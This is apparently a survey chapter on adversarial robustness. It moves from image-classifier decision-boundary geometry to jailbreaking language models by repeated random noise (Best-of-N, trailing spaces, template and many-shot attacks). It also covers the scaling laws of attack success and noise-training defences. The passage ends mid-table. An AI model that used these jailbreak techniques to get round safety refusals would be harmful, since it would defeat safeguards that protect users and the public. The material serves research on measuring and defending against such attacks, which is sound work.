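Ford and colleagues measured this relationship on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then looked for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly shifts the picture in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. For a linear classifier, the distance to the nearest error would be 2.33 times that noise level. Most pictures came close to this ratio. An adversarially trained network deviated from it the most, and its errors were further away than the ratio predicts.

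They also tested the theorem by taking 1,000 noisy copies of each picture and estimating the median distance from the copies to the nearest error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the maximum that the error rate allows. The networks would therefore have to make fewer mistakes in noise for errors to be much further from noisy pictures.

The formula can be far off for individual images. Under noise with $\sigma=0.08$, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at a chosen wrong class found one at 0.189. But an attack free to pick any wrong class found an error at only 0.024, where the network's label was "indri", a kind of lemur. This error lay across a different part of the decision boundary from the errors found in noise.

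The rule failed altogether for a network adversarially trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This network resisted small perturbations but was only 78.2% accurate under noise with $\sigma=0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to apply a threshold to each pixel, a highly nonlinear operation that blocks small changes.

Newer measurements confirm that the boundary around a typical picture is not one flat surface. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around 100 CIFAR-10 pictures for the direction in which the boundary was closest, then for the closest point at right angles to that direction, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. With a linear classifier with ten classes, the search would have found no boundary after the ninth direction.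 The boundary also curved more in these directions than in random ones, though adversarial training flattened it.

The half-space formula assumes a single flat boundary, but it can still be roughly right when there are several. Suppose 50 flat boundaries surround an image at equal distances and at right angles to one another. If they produce a total error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$, each one accounts for about 0.02% and lies at a distance of 0.35. A single boundary with the same total error rate would lie at 0.23. This modest difference may explain why the formula works roughly for networks with complicated boundaries.

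### The error rate that a given distance requires

The formula also gives the error rate in noise required for a desired distance to the nearest error. For a distance of 0.5 with $\sigma=0.1$, the error rate has to fall to $\Phi(-5)$, about 3 in 10 million. The last column of the table shows how many noisy copies of a single picture the classifier would have to label without a mistake before a tester could be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

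| Distance to the nearest error | Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Error-free trials needed per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 44 | 130 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 740 | 2,200 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 32,000 | 95,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 10 million |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |
| 1.0 | 1 in 10²³ | 4 × 10²³ |

Checking a distance of 0.5 for all 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set would take about 100 billion trials. Real networks fall far short of this standard. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noise with $\sigma=0.1$, and when they tested it on the same noise, its error rate was at least 1 in 1,000 on about 40% of the test pictures. For ImageNet, they calculated that even with noise of $\sigma=0.6$, the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ to keep errors more than a distance of 5 away, and changes of that size are almost invisible.

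Testing with stronger noise takes fewer trials. At $\sigma=0.2$, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an error rate of 0.6%, which a tester can check with only a few hundred trials per picture. But the tester then has to extrapolate from distant errors to near ones, and the panda photograph shows how that can go wrong.

Ordinary noise tests look even weaker if we fix the total length of the noise at $L$ instead of fixing its strength per pixel. Then $\sigma=L/\sqrt{n}$, and the error rate becomes $\Phi(-r\sqrt{n}/L)$, which shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this for noise drawn uniformly from a ball in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They also trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and attacked them, typically succeeding on about 90% of the test pictures.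 They then tested each of these vulnerable pictures with 2,000 random perturbations up to twice as long as the attack, and only 0.17% of the pictures were misclassified even once.

The share rose to 2.6% with perturbations up to five times as long as the attack, and to 41% with perturbations up to ten times as long. If the boundary were flat, the formula would give each picture only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing in 2,000 tries at the longest length, far below 41%. Either the attack had missed closer errors, or the boundary bends towards the picture further out. On ImageNet, where the pictures have about 50 times as many dimensions, perturbations ten times as long as the attack caused a failure on 2.5% of the vulnerable pictures for one network and 1.4% for another.

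### Attacks as a measure of risk in noise

Ford and colleagues concluded that errors under random noise and adversarial examples are manifestations of the same phenomenon. The geometry supports this conclusion to the extent that a single region of errors can produce both. But it doesn't follow that one can infer the size of one problem from the size of the other, as safety engineers do when they treat a successful attack as a sign that random disturbances are dangerous too.

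Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, tested that practice with perturbations that range from pure noise to the attack itself. Take a successful attack that moved the picture in direction $v$. Draw Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in each dimension, add $\kappa$ times $v$, and rescale the result to the length of the attack. With the concentration factor $\kappa$ at 0, this is noise with no preferred direction, and as $\kappa$ grows the perturbations close in on $v$. The average cosine of the angle between a perturbation and $v$ is about

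$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{n+\kappa^2}}$$

Rossolini suggests $n^{1/4}$ as a reference value for $\kappa$, which is about 20 for ImageNet. The cosine is then 0.05, so the perturbations point only slightly towards the attack. For ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, PGD with a maximum length of 1 succeeded on 99.9% of pictures, but only 5.3% of the perturbations at the reference value caused an error. Reaching 25% required raising $\kappa$ to 68. Pure noise was even less effective. A search that tried up to 700,000 random perturbations per picture found errors on far fewer pictures than the attacks did, except when the perturbations were large.

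A flat boundary would produce much of this gap. At a cosine of 0.05, a perturbation crosses a flat boundary perpendicular to $v$ only if the boundary lies within about 5% of the attack's length. But a single flat boundary can't explain why the attacks differ, because they should then all find the same direction. A one-step attack succeeded on only 80% of pictures, but its directions carried a risk of 11.7% at the reference value, more than twice that of PGD. Pictures therefore seem to have several error regions nearby, and the strongest attacks often end up in narrow ones that noise would hardly ever hit.

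The two kinds of error also affect somewhat different pictures. At low values of $\kappa$, the pictures at risk were mostly those the network had classified with low confidence. Pictures it had classified confidently began to fail in large numbers only when the perturbations were much closer to the attack.

### Exponential misalignment

The half-space formula relates an error rate to a distance, but it doesn't explain why there are errors around nearly every picture. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the reason in the size of the network's categories. They define a category as the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the category "cat", they start from random pixels and adjust them step by step until the network classifies the image as a cat with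 that much confidence. The results usually still look like random pixels to a human.

They then estimate how many dimensions each category occupies, using a measure that counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072. Real photographs of a class varied in only about 10 dimensions by the same measure, and about 20 by another. Because volume grows exponentially with dimension, the network accepts exponentially many inputs as cats that no human would, which they call "exponential misalignment." A category that fills nearly the whole space comes close to every point in it, so every photograph of a dog is near an input that the network classifies as a cat.

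Among 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had categories with fewer dimensions, although nobody had trained them for that. Even the most robust networks needed about 250 dimensions. In the lowest-dimensional categories of these networks, some samples began to look like horses or dogs.

This account and Ford's imply that developers should fix different things. Noise tests sample only the neighbourhood of real photographs, whereas the excess volume that Salvatore and colleagues describe is mostly far from any photograph. However, their evidence is a correlation between two quantities that are not fully independent. Random images already vary in all 3,072 dimensions, so if small adjustments are enough to make a network classify them as cats, the adjusted images will also vary in nearly all of those dimensions. High dimension and short distance may therefore partly measure the same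 thing.

An experiment with artificial pictures supports the idea that attacks exploit inputs that would never occur naturally. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained a network on 66 million computer-drawn curves to decide whether a curve crosses itself. The network was 98.75% accurate, but small attacks on the pixels cut its accuracy to 12.86%. When the attack could change only the parameters of the drawing program, so that every result was a genuine drawing of a curve, accuracy never fell below 94.8%.

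### From pixels to prompts

A language model turns each token of a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers, and its later calculations change continuously with these numbers, so the geometry applies directly to embeddings. A prompt of 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token is a point in 81,920 dimensions. If noise of scale $\sigma$ in the embeddings made a model comply with a harmful request 1% of the time, and the boundary between refusing and complying were flat, the nearest failure would be more than 120 times closer to the original prompt than the typical noisy point. Randomized smoothing, a defence that averages a classifier's answers over random noise, relies on the same relationship between error rates and distances.

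However, only someone who runs the model on their own hardware can feed it arbitrary embeddings. Everyone else has to type text, which limits them to the points that correspond to real tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ prompts of length 20, but they are isolated points, and none may be near where the boundary comes closest. An attacker also can't take a small step in the best direction, because the smallest possible step replaces a whole token. The GCG attack uses the continuous calculation to shortlist promising replacements and then tests them, which accounts for many of its 256,000 forward passes.

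Random typos have a counterpart to the isoperimetric inequality, but it is too weak to be of much use. Suppose noise alters each of a prompt's $n$ characters independently, and a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions make the model fail. A standard result, McDiarmid's inequality, then implies that the average noisy version is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\mu)}{2}}$$

character changes away from a failing one. For 200 characters and a failure rate of 1%, that is about 21 changes. If the noise affects 2% of characters, a typical noisy prompt contains only 4 typos, so the guaranteed failure may be several times further away than the noise itself reaches. With Gaussian noise on images it was the other way round, and the guaranteed error was 24 times closer.

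Exponential misalignment might also occur in language models. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that for any given next token, exponentially many gibberish sequences make a model predict it confidently. They cite earlier work that used such sequences in attacks, but they measured exponential misalignment only for images.

The biggest difference is that a one-letter edit can change the correct response, as with "bombe", while a complete paraphrase can leave the request exactly as harmful. Distance is therefore a poor way to decide which changes belong in the perturbation set. Attackers also aren't limited to small changes. They can rewrite a request as a long story that is far from the original by any count of edits, and a failure rate measured on typos gives no information about how often such rewrites succeed.

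## How safety-trained models respond to noisy prompts, once and over many attempts

Researchers test language models directly because distances between images are a poor guide to which wordings get past a refusal. They add random noise to harmful requests and count how often a model complies. A single noisy version usually fails, but noise takes almost no effort to add, and someone who keeps trying new versions of the same request often gets an answer eventually. Researchers disagree about how fast the odds improve with the number of attempts. It is also unclear when an attacker would do better to search for a prompt than to keep trying random variations.

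### Twenty-five noisy versions of each request

In an early broad test, *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) took 450 harmful requests from 45 categories and made 25 random variants of each, altering 5% of the characters. Some variants had characters replaced, inserted or deleted at random positions. Others kept all the original characters and added one block of random ones before, after or in the middle of the text. The test covered 17 fairly small open-weight models, three of which had extra defences. Each model always chose its most probable next token, so repeating the unaltered request would have produced the same answer.

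Noise increased the share of requests that the safety-trained models (from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families) complied with, by up to 11 to 21 percentage points depending on the model. Character edits increased compliance more than inserted blocks did, in some models at least twice as much. Vega and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which complied with 34.9% of the clean requests. Deleting characters added 9.3 points, nearly twice as much as any other kind of noise. A system prompt that asked for safe answers helped but didn't cancel the effect of noise. With that prompt, Llama 3 8B complied with 9.1% of the clean requests, and deletions still added 10.7 points.

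These gains come from comparing 25 attempts with one, so they don't show that a single misspelt request is more likely to succeed than a single clean one, which is the concern of average-case robustness. When Vega and colleagues let the models sample their answers at random, trying the clean request 25 times also raised the success rate, and adding noise to those tries mostly lowered it. Character deletion was an exception for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

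The automated judge that labelled the answers also made mistakes. The researchers checked 1,220 sets of 25 answers by hand. For replaced characters, the judge flagged at least one answer in 20% of the sets that contained no harmful answers. Requiring three flagged answers reduced this to 5%, but then the judge missed 10% of the sets that contained a harmful answer. The reported gains rely on thresholds of this kind, so for character edits the criterion for a successful attack is stricter than in the usual attack success rate, which needs only one harmful answer.

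### Why a misspelling can weaken a refusal

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most common words have their own token, but a misspelt word doesn't, so the tokenizer breaks it into pieces. "Apple" may be one token, while "apepl" may become "ap", "e" and "pl". Vega and colleagues suspect that character edits work so well because safety training data rarely contain such sequences of pieces. The model would then not have learned to refuse them, though it can still work out what the request means. A block of random characters leaves most of the request's own tokens intact, which would explain its weaker effect.

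There is good evidence that models still understand oddly split text. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested models on school maths problems with every character as a separate token. Accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.4% for Qwen3-30B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. Splitting each word at a random point lowered either model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Typing errors did far more harm. When 30% of the words had four errors each, Qwen3-30B solved only 48.2% of the problems with its reasoning mode off. Too much noise therefore defeats the attacker's purpose, because the model no longer understands the request well enough to answer it.

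The claim about refusals is less well supported. Zhuo and colleagues tested maths, not refusals. Vega and colleagues compared kinds of noise that differ in more than their tokens, since an edit can also disguise an alarming word. A cleaner test would split correctly spelt harmful requests into unusual tokens and count how many the model refuses.

Unusual splits can't be the whole explanation, because noise can weaken refusals without changing the tokens. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) added Gaussian noise directly to the embeddings of harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the median share of answers that an automated judge flagged as unsafe was zero at a noise level of 0.013 and 18% at 0.017. By 0.04, the answers were no longer fluent. This suggests that a request only has to be unfamiliar enough for the refusal training not to work on it while still being familiar enough to be understood,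 and that the range of noise levels that meets both conditions can be narrow.

A familiar token can also undermine a model's safety training. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) appended a space or another single-character token to the end of a model's input. Most of the open-source models they tested then gave harmful answers with very high probability, and Claude and GPT-3.5 showed the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues traced the effect to the contexts in which lone spaces occur in the training data, which encourage lists and other formatted answers. This tendency overrode the training to refuse. People often type stray spaces by accident, but chat software usually adds its own markers after the user's text, so a trailing space may not be the last thing the model receives.

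### How repetition turns noise into an attack

Suppose that a random noisy version of a harmful request succeeds with probability $p$. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p=0.1\%$, a thousand attempts succeed 63% of the time.

Here $p$ is the request's average-case failure rate under the noise. As $N$ grows, the formula approaches 1 for every request with $p$ above zero and stays at 0 for the rest. Unlimited random attempts would therefore expose the worst-case risk over all the versions that the noise can produce. For the earlier example, with 20 failing versions among 100,000, about 3,500 random attempts give an even chance of finding at least one.

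The success rate over many attempts depends on how $p$ varies across requests, as well as on its average. If half the requests have $p=0.2\%$ and the other half have $p=0$, the average is still 0.1%, but a thousand attempts per request succeed at least once on only 43% of requests. The table adds a more extreme case with the same average.

| Attempts per request | All requests at 0.1% | Half at 0.2%, half at zero | One in 100 at 10%, the rest at zero |
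|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 1.0% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these three models. Putting the average rate into the formula always gives the highest success rate possible for that average, because when rates differ between requests, some attempts go to requests on which the model has already failed.

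Real requests differ widely in how often their noisy versions succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 noisy versions of each of 100 harmful requests on three undefended open-weight models. On Gemma-2-9B, 4.3% of single attempts succeeded. If every request had shared that rate, about 99% of them would have had at least one success in 100 attempts, but only 62% did. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had single-attempt success rates of 11% and 17%. If those rates had been the same for every request, 100 attempts would have broken practically all of them, but they broke 89% on Llama and 92% on Qwen.

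The formula also applies to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, then 1,000 safe answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. A high success rate after thousands of attempts therefore means little unless people have checked the flagged answers.

### Up to 10,000 attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models up to 10,000 noisy versions of each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The noise scrambled letters within words, switched capitals at random and altered some characters, so the results looked much stranger than ordinary typing errors. GPT-4o complied at least once with 89% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 78% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%. When asked once without noise, Claude complied with 0.6% of the requests and Gemini with none. With 100 noisy versions per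 request, the rate was already 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4o, where the 100 versions cost about $9. The later conference version of the paper reports that the method also worked on o1, an early reasoning model.

Some of this success comes from asking repeatedly, since these models sample their answers at random. To separate the effect of noise from that of repetition, Hughes and colleagues also sent the clean request 500 times. Compared with this baseline, 500 attempts with noise succeeded 3.5 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 22 times as often on GPT-4o. Vega and colleagues had found that noise mostly reduced success when the model sampled its answers. The two results may differ because Hughes and colleagues used much heavier noise, more attempts and more capable models, but neither experiment varied these one at a time.

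A noisy prompt that worked once often failed the next time. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts again, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer 46% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 15%. The $p$ in the formula therefore reflects randomness in both the noise and the model's answer. The researchers found no pattern in which noise worked on which request. But a request that took many attempts on one model usually took many on another, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models.

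### The power law and its explanation

Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) approximately followed a power law in the number of attempts:

$$-\log(\text{ASR})=aN^{-b}$$

When the success rate is close to 1, the left-hand side is almost equal to the share of requests that are still unbroken. The exponent $b$ determines how fast the left-hand side shrinks as attempts increase. At $b=0.3$, every tenfold increase in attempts halves it. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

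*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that a single request's chance of surviving falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. It also showed how the average over requests can still follow a power law. For small $p$, $(1-p)^N$ is about $e^{-Np}$, so a request is likely to survive $N$ attempts only if its $p$ is below roughly $1/N$. The share of unbroken requests is therefore close to the share with $p<1/N$. If the distribution of $p$ across requests has a density proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero, that share is proportional to $N^{-b}$.

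Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law requires this kind of tail. They used this result to explain an exception in the data from Hughes and colleagues. Attack success on Llama 3 8B had grown faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, leaving no tail of very hard ones.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with the right kind of tail. In one of their simulations, where $p$ averages 9% and $b$ is 0.4, about 26% of requests survive 100 attempts, 11% survive 1,000 and 4% survive 10,000. If every request had a $p$ of 9%, fewer than one in 10,000 would survive even 100 attempts.

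### Biroli's drifting exponent

Biroli disputes the power law. His model borrows from the physics of particles that escape over an energy barrier. A noisy version of a request gets an unsafe answer with probability

$$p=e^{-\alpha-\eta/T}$$

with a cap at 1. The baseline barrier $\alpha$ belongs to the request and is the same for all its noisy versions. Each noisy version also draws an extra barrier $\eta$ at random from an exponential distribution, and the rate $\beta$ of that distribution again depends on the request. The sampling temperature $T$, which controls how random the model's answers are, affects only the extra barrier. Across requests, $\alpha$ and $\log\beta$ both follow bell curves. The five parameters are the averages and spreads of the two bell curves and the correlation between them.

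When an attacker takes one answer per noisy version, the outcome depends only on each request's average success rate. The dispute over $N$ is therefore about how these averages are distributed across requests. Feng and colleagues assume a Beta distribution, while Biroli's model gives an approximately log-normal one. A log-normal distribution has far fewer requests with extremely low success rates, so the attacker runs out of hard requests sooner.

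The next table compares the log-normal distribution that Biroli's parameters imply for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (middle column) with a power law that has the same first two values (last column).

| Success rate per attempt | Share of requests below it, log-normal | Share of requests below it, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.31% | 1.3% |
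| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.22% |

Under the power law, each row is about a sixth of the one above. Under the log-normal, each row is smaller than the one above by a factor that grows from about 6 to 25 and then to more than 100, because the exponent rises. The two curves separate only after most requests have been broken. Hughes and colleagues tested 159 requests, and after 10,000 attempts on GPT-4o only about 17 were still unbroken, too few to show much of the tail.

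Biroli tested the statistical model on 400 harmful requests, using two Qwen2.5 language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. He drew 100 noisy versions of each request and 300 answers to each version, and fitted the statistical model's five parameters to these data. A separate run used 10,000 noisy versions with one answer each. For both language models, the predicted share of unbroken requests was typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the measured share, while the Beta distribution was off by a factor of about 1.7 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one. With stricter judges included, the Beta distribution's errors ranged from a factor of 1.3 to 2, and those of a plain power law from 1.4 to 20. The statistical model's extra parameters don't explain its advantage, because the growth with $N$ depends almost entirely on the mean and spread of the log-normal, and the Beta distribution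 also has two parameters.

The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Under a Beta distribution, the exponent would also start near zero, so the low starting value is weak evidence. But the exponent would then level off, and Biroli found no sign of that.

Beyond about a thousand attempts, the share of requests still unbroken fell exponentially, as other researchers had reported. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once only that one remains unbroken, it alone determines the curve. In smaller random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential phase began earlier, as this explanation predicts.

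The biggest weakness is the harmfulness labels. People who checked a sample of answers agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful verdicts, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's and 88% of those both judges shared. The statistical model's forecasts were just as accurate with the stricter labels, so its general form seems sound even though its absolute rates are not. All five language models were small and open-weight, and most of the noise was in the embeddings, which an ordinary user can't alter. A smaller run with character noise on one language model produced distributions of the same shape.

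Biroli's argument is the stronger one for these small models, and the older results also weakly support it. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which the attack ended up most successful, and their curve for GPT-4o bent towards faster progress. A developer who fits a power law to a small test would probably underestimate what a patient attacker can do.

Neither distribution allows for requests that can never succeed. With the stricter labels, up to 43 of Biroli's 400 requests failed on all 10,000 attempts. For any one of them, this shows only that $p$ is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Some may never succeed under this noise, and the success rate would then level off below 100%, as in the example where half the requests had $p=0$.

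### Random attempts and optimized search at equal cost

Random noise can overtake an optimized attack if both get many attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues compared random letter changes with suffixes from ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial prompts. The suffixes were more successful on the first attempt, but noise was ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, noise had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and the suffixes on 75.2%. However, this version of ADV-LLM had been trained against a Llama 3 model rather than GPT-4.1-mini. On the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, its suffixes succeeded on every request and noise on 97.6%. Another optimized attack, which rewrote the whole request, also outperformed noise on GPT-4.1-mini, succeeding on nearly 100% of requests.

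Attacks that make the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computation, because PAIR's rewriting and GCG's testing of candidates take far more than a random edit. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (*Risk Under Pressure*, 2026) therefore counted the arithmetic operations in every step, including the judge's. They measured the average computation per request that each attack needed to succeed on half of 200 HarmBench requests within ten steps. Their random attack picks one of eight fixed templates, such as a role-play framing or an encoding, and applies it to the request.

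| Model | Random templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Tulu 3, after its first stage of fine-tuning | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

*Trillions of operations per request needed to break half the requests*

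Choosing templates at random took the fewest resources to reach a 50% success rate on every model in the table. Its advantage over GCG grew with model size. GCG needed 20 times as many resources on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while the templates needed less than three times as many. The templates didn't always have the highest final success rate, though. After ten steps on the Qwen3 model, PAIR had broken 98% of the requests and the templates 86%, while on the final Tulu 3 model the templates had broken 90% and PAIR 79%.

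The comparison favours the templates in two ways. People had already found disguises that work, so the attacker didn't have to search for them. GCG also ran for only ten steps of 128 candidates, which comes to 1,280 forward passes for testing candidates, about 0.5% of the 256,000 in its default setting. The results therefore show which attack is efficient when compute is limited, but not which would work better with much more compute. Random typos would take as little compute per attempt as the templates, but Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test them, so their results don't show how many attempts typos would need.

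An attacker can combine searching and guessing by finding a prompt that raises $p$ and then trying it many times. Hughes and colleagues prefixed each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a long series of examples of harmful compliance. Without noise, this prefix succeeded on only 6.3% of the requests. Combined with noise, it reduced the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

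*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two more recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, compared with 8.5% and 5.0% for adaptive searches in which another model kept rewriting the prompt.

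## Training and defending with random noise

Developers can use random noise to strengthen refusals as well as to test them. In noise training, they randomly perturb the training prompts and teach the model to respond correctly anyway. They can also leave the model unchanged, make several noisy copies of each user prompt, and take a majority vote over the model's answers to block attacks. For image classifiers, there is a proof that no sufficiently small attack can change the result of this kind of vote. The proof doesn't apply to chatbots, where the same defence depends on assumptions about the attack.

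### How noise training works

Noise training repeats one short procedure many times:

1. Take a training prompt $x$ and its correct behaviour $y$, either a refusal or a helpful answer.
2. Draw a perturbation $g$ at random from a chosen distribution $\mu$.
3. Run the model on $g(x)$ and calculate the loss, with $y$ still as the target.
4. Adjust the model's weights slightly to reduce that loss.

The procedure adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize the average-case risk $R_{\text{avg}}(h_\theta)$. One draw of random noise per step is enough, because the adjustments from many draws average out to the adjustment that would reduce the expected loss.

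Common perturbations therefore influence the model most. In the earlier example, 20 of a request's 100,000 noisy versions got a harmful answer. If a developer goes through the training data 100 times and draws a new version each time, there is only a 2% chance that the model trains on any of those 20. Noise training can still fix the model's answers to those versions, but only if what it learns from other versions also applies to them.

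The developer must choose where to add the noise. Random character edits look most like real typos, but they can change a prompt's meaning, as with "bomb" and "bombe", which makes $y$ the wrong target. If the noise is added to the embeddings, the developer can adjust its strength $\sigma$ smoothly, but the result no longer corresponds to any text. Noise in the hidden activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next, alters what the model has already computed about the prompt. This might simulate many unusual wordings at once, but nobody can list which ones.

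Noise that is too weak teaches the model nothing new, while noise that is too strong makes a prompt unreadable, so that neither a refusal nor an answer is clearly correct. Harmless training prompts need noise as much as harmful ones, because a model that saw typos only in harmful prompts could learn to refuse anything misspelt.

### Artificial typos and real ones

Before chatbots, machine translation researchers tested whether training on artificial typos prepares a model for real ones. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained networks that read words letter by letter to translate French, German and Czech into English. They collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays and substituted them into transcripts of TED talks. For artificial noise, they scrambled the letters of each word or replaced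 one letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. The table gives the French results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Scrambled words | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 17.4 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 38.9 | 1.1 | 16.9 |
| Scrambled words | 39.5 | 3.1 | 39.7 | 16.6 |
| Real errors | 28.8 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 36.0 |
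| All three mixed | 37.0 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of noise helped almost only against that kind, and neither kind of artificial noise helped with real errors. When Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors, they found that a third were phonetic, such as "Tut" written as "Tud", and another third were missing letters. Their artificial noise produced neither type of error. Training on real errors worked much better, but the training and test errors came from the same lists, so the model had already seen some of the test misspellings.

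Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a better result by changing the artificial noise. Each word had a 60% chance of staying clean and a 10% chance of each of four edits: deleting a letter, inserting one, substituting one or swapping two neighbours. They also drew new noise each time the model saw a sentence, whereas Belinkov and Bisk had made one fixed noisy copy of the data. With real errors in 39% of the German words, the score rose from 12.5 to 23.3. This recovered half of the points lost to the errors, compared with 28% for French and 21% for Czech.

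Deletion mattered most. Without it, the German score fell back from 23.3 to 15.0, while leaving out swaps made almost no difference. This fits the earlier finding that missing letters are among the most common real errors, and suggests that artificial noise works when it includes the kinds of mistake found in real text, even at the wrong frequencies.

The benefit was clear only for heavily misspelt text. When 2.4% of the German words had errors, noise training raised the score by 0.2 points, but it lowered the score on clean text by 0.7. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Noise training also made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where Karpukhin and colleagues think the main difficulty is vocabulary and style. For example, some French speakers shorten "catholique" to "catho", a spelling that random edits would hardly ever produce. A developer who wants a model to handle dialect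 or slang would therefore need examples of them.

### Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, applied noise training to refusals. Their method, Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training, uses random perturbations despite its name. To find the layers where noise does the most damage, they first drew Gaussian noise, rescaled it to match the mean and standard deviation of a layer's activations, and added it while the model wrote its answer. They describe such perturbations as small, but the rescaling makes the noise as large as the activations.

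On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding noise to the most vulnerable layer led to unsafe answers for 41% of 100 harmful requests. Adding noise to each layer separately produced at least one unsafe answer for 96% of the requests. The model has 32 layers, so part of the increase comes from making 32 attempts.

They then collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which noise had turned a safe answer into an unsafe one, and used 60% of these for training. For each training case, they added random noise to the layer where it had caused the unsafe answer and trained the model to give its original safe answer. Because they selected prompts and layers by past failures, this isn't pure average-case training.

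Training took only 20 steps. Afterwards they blended the new weights with the old ones:

$$\theta=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{trained}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}}$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five percentage points of the original. The table shows the three models that already had safety training. AdvBench and HEx-PHI are sets of harmful requests, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

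| Model | $\lambda$ | Attack success, worst layer | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, HEx-PHI | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
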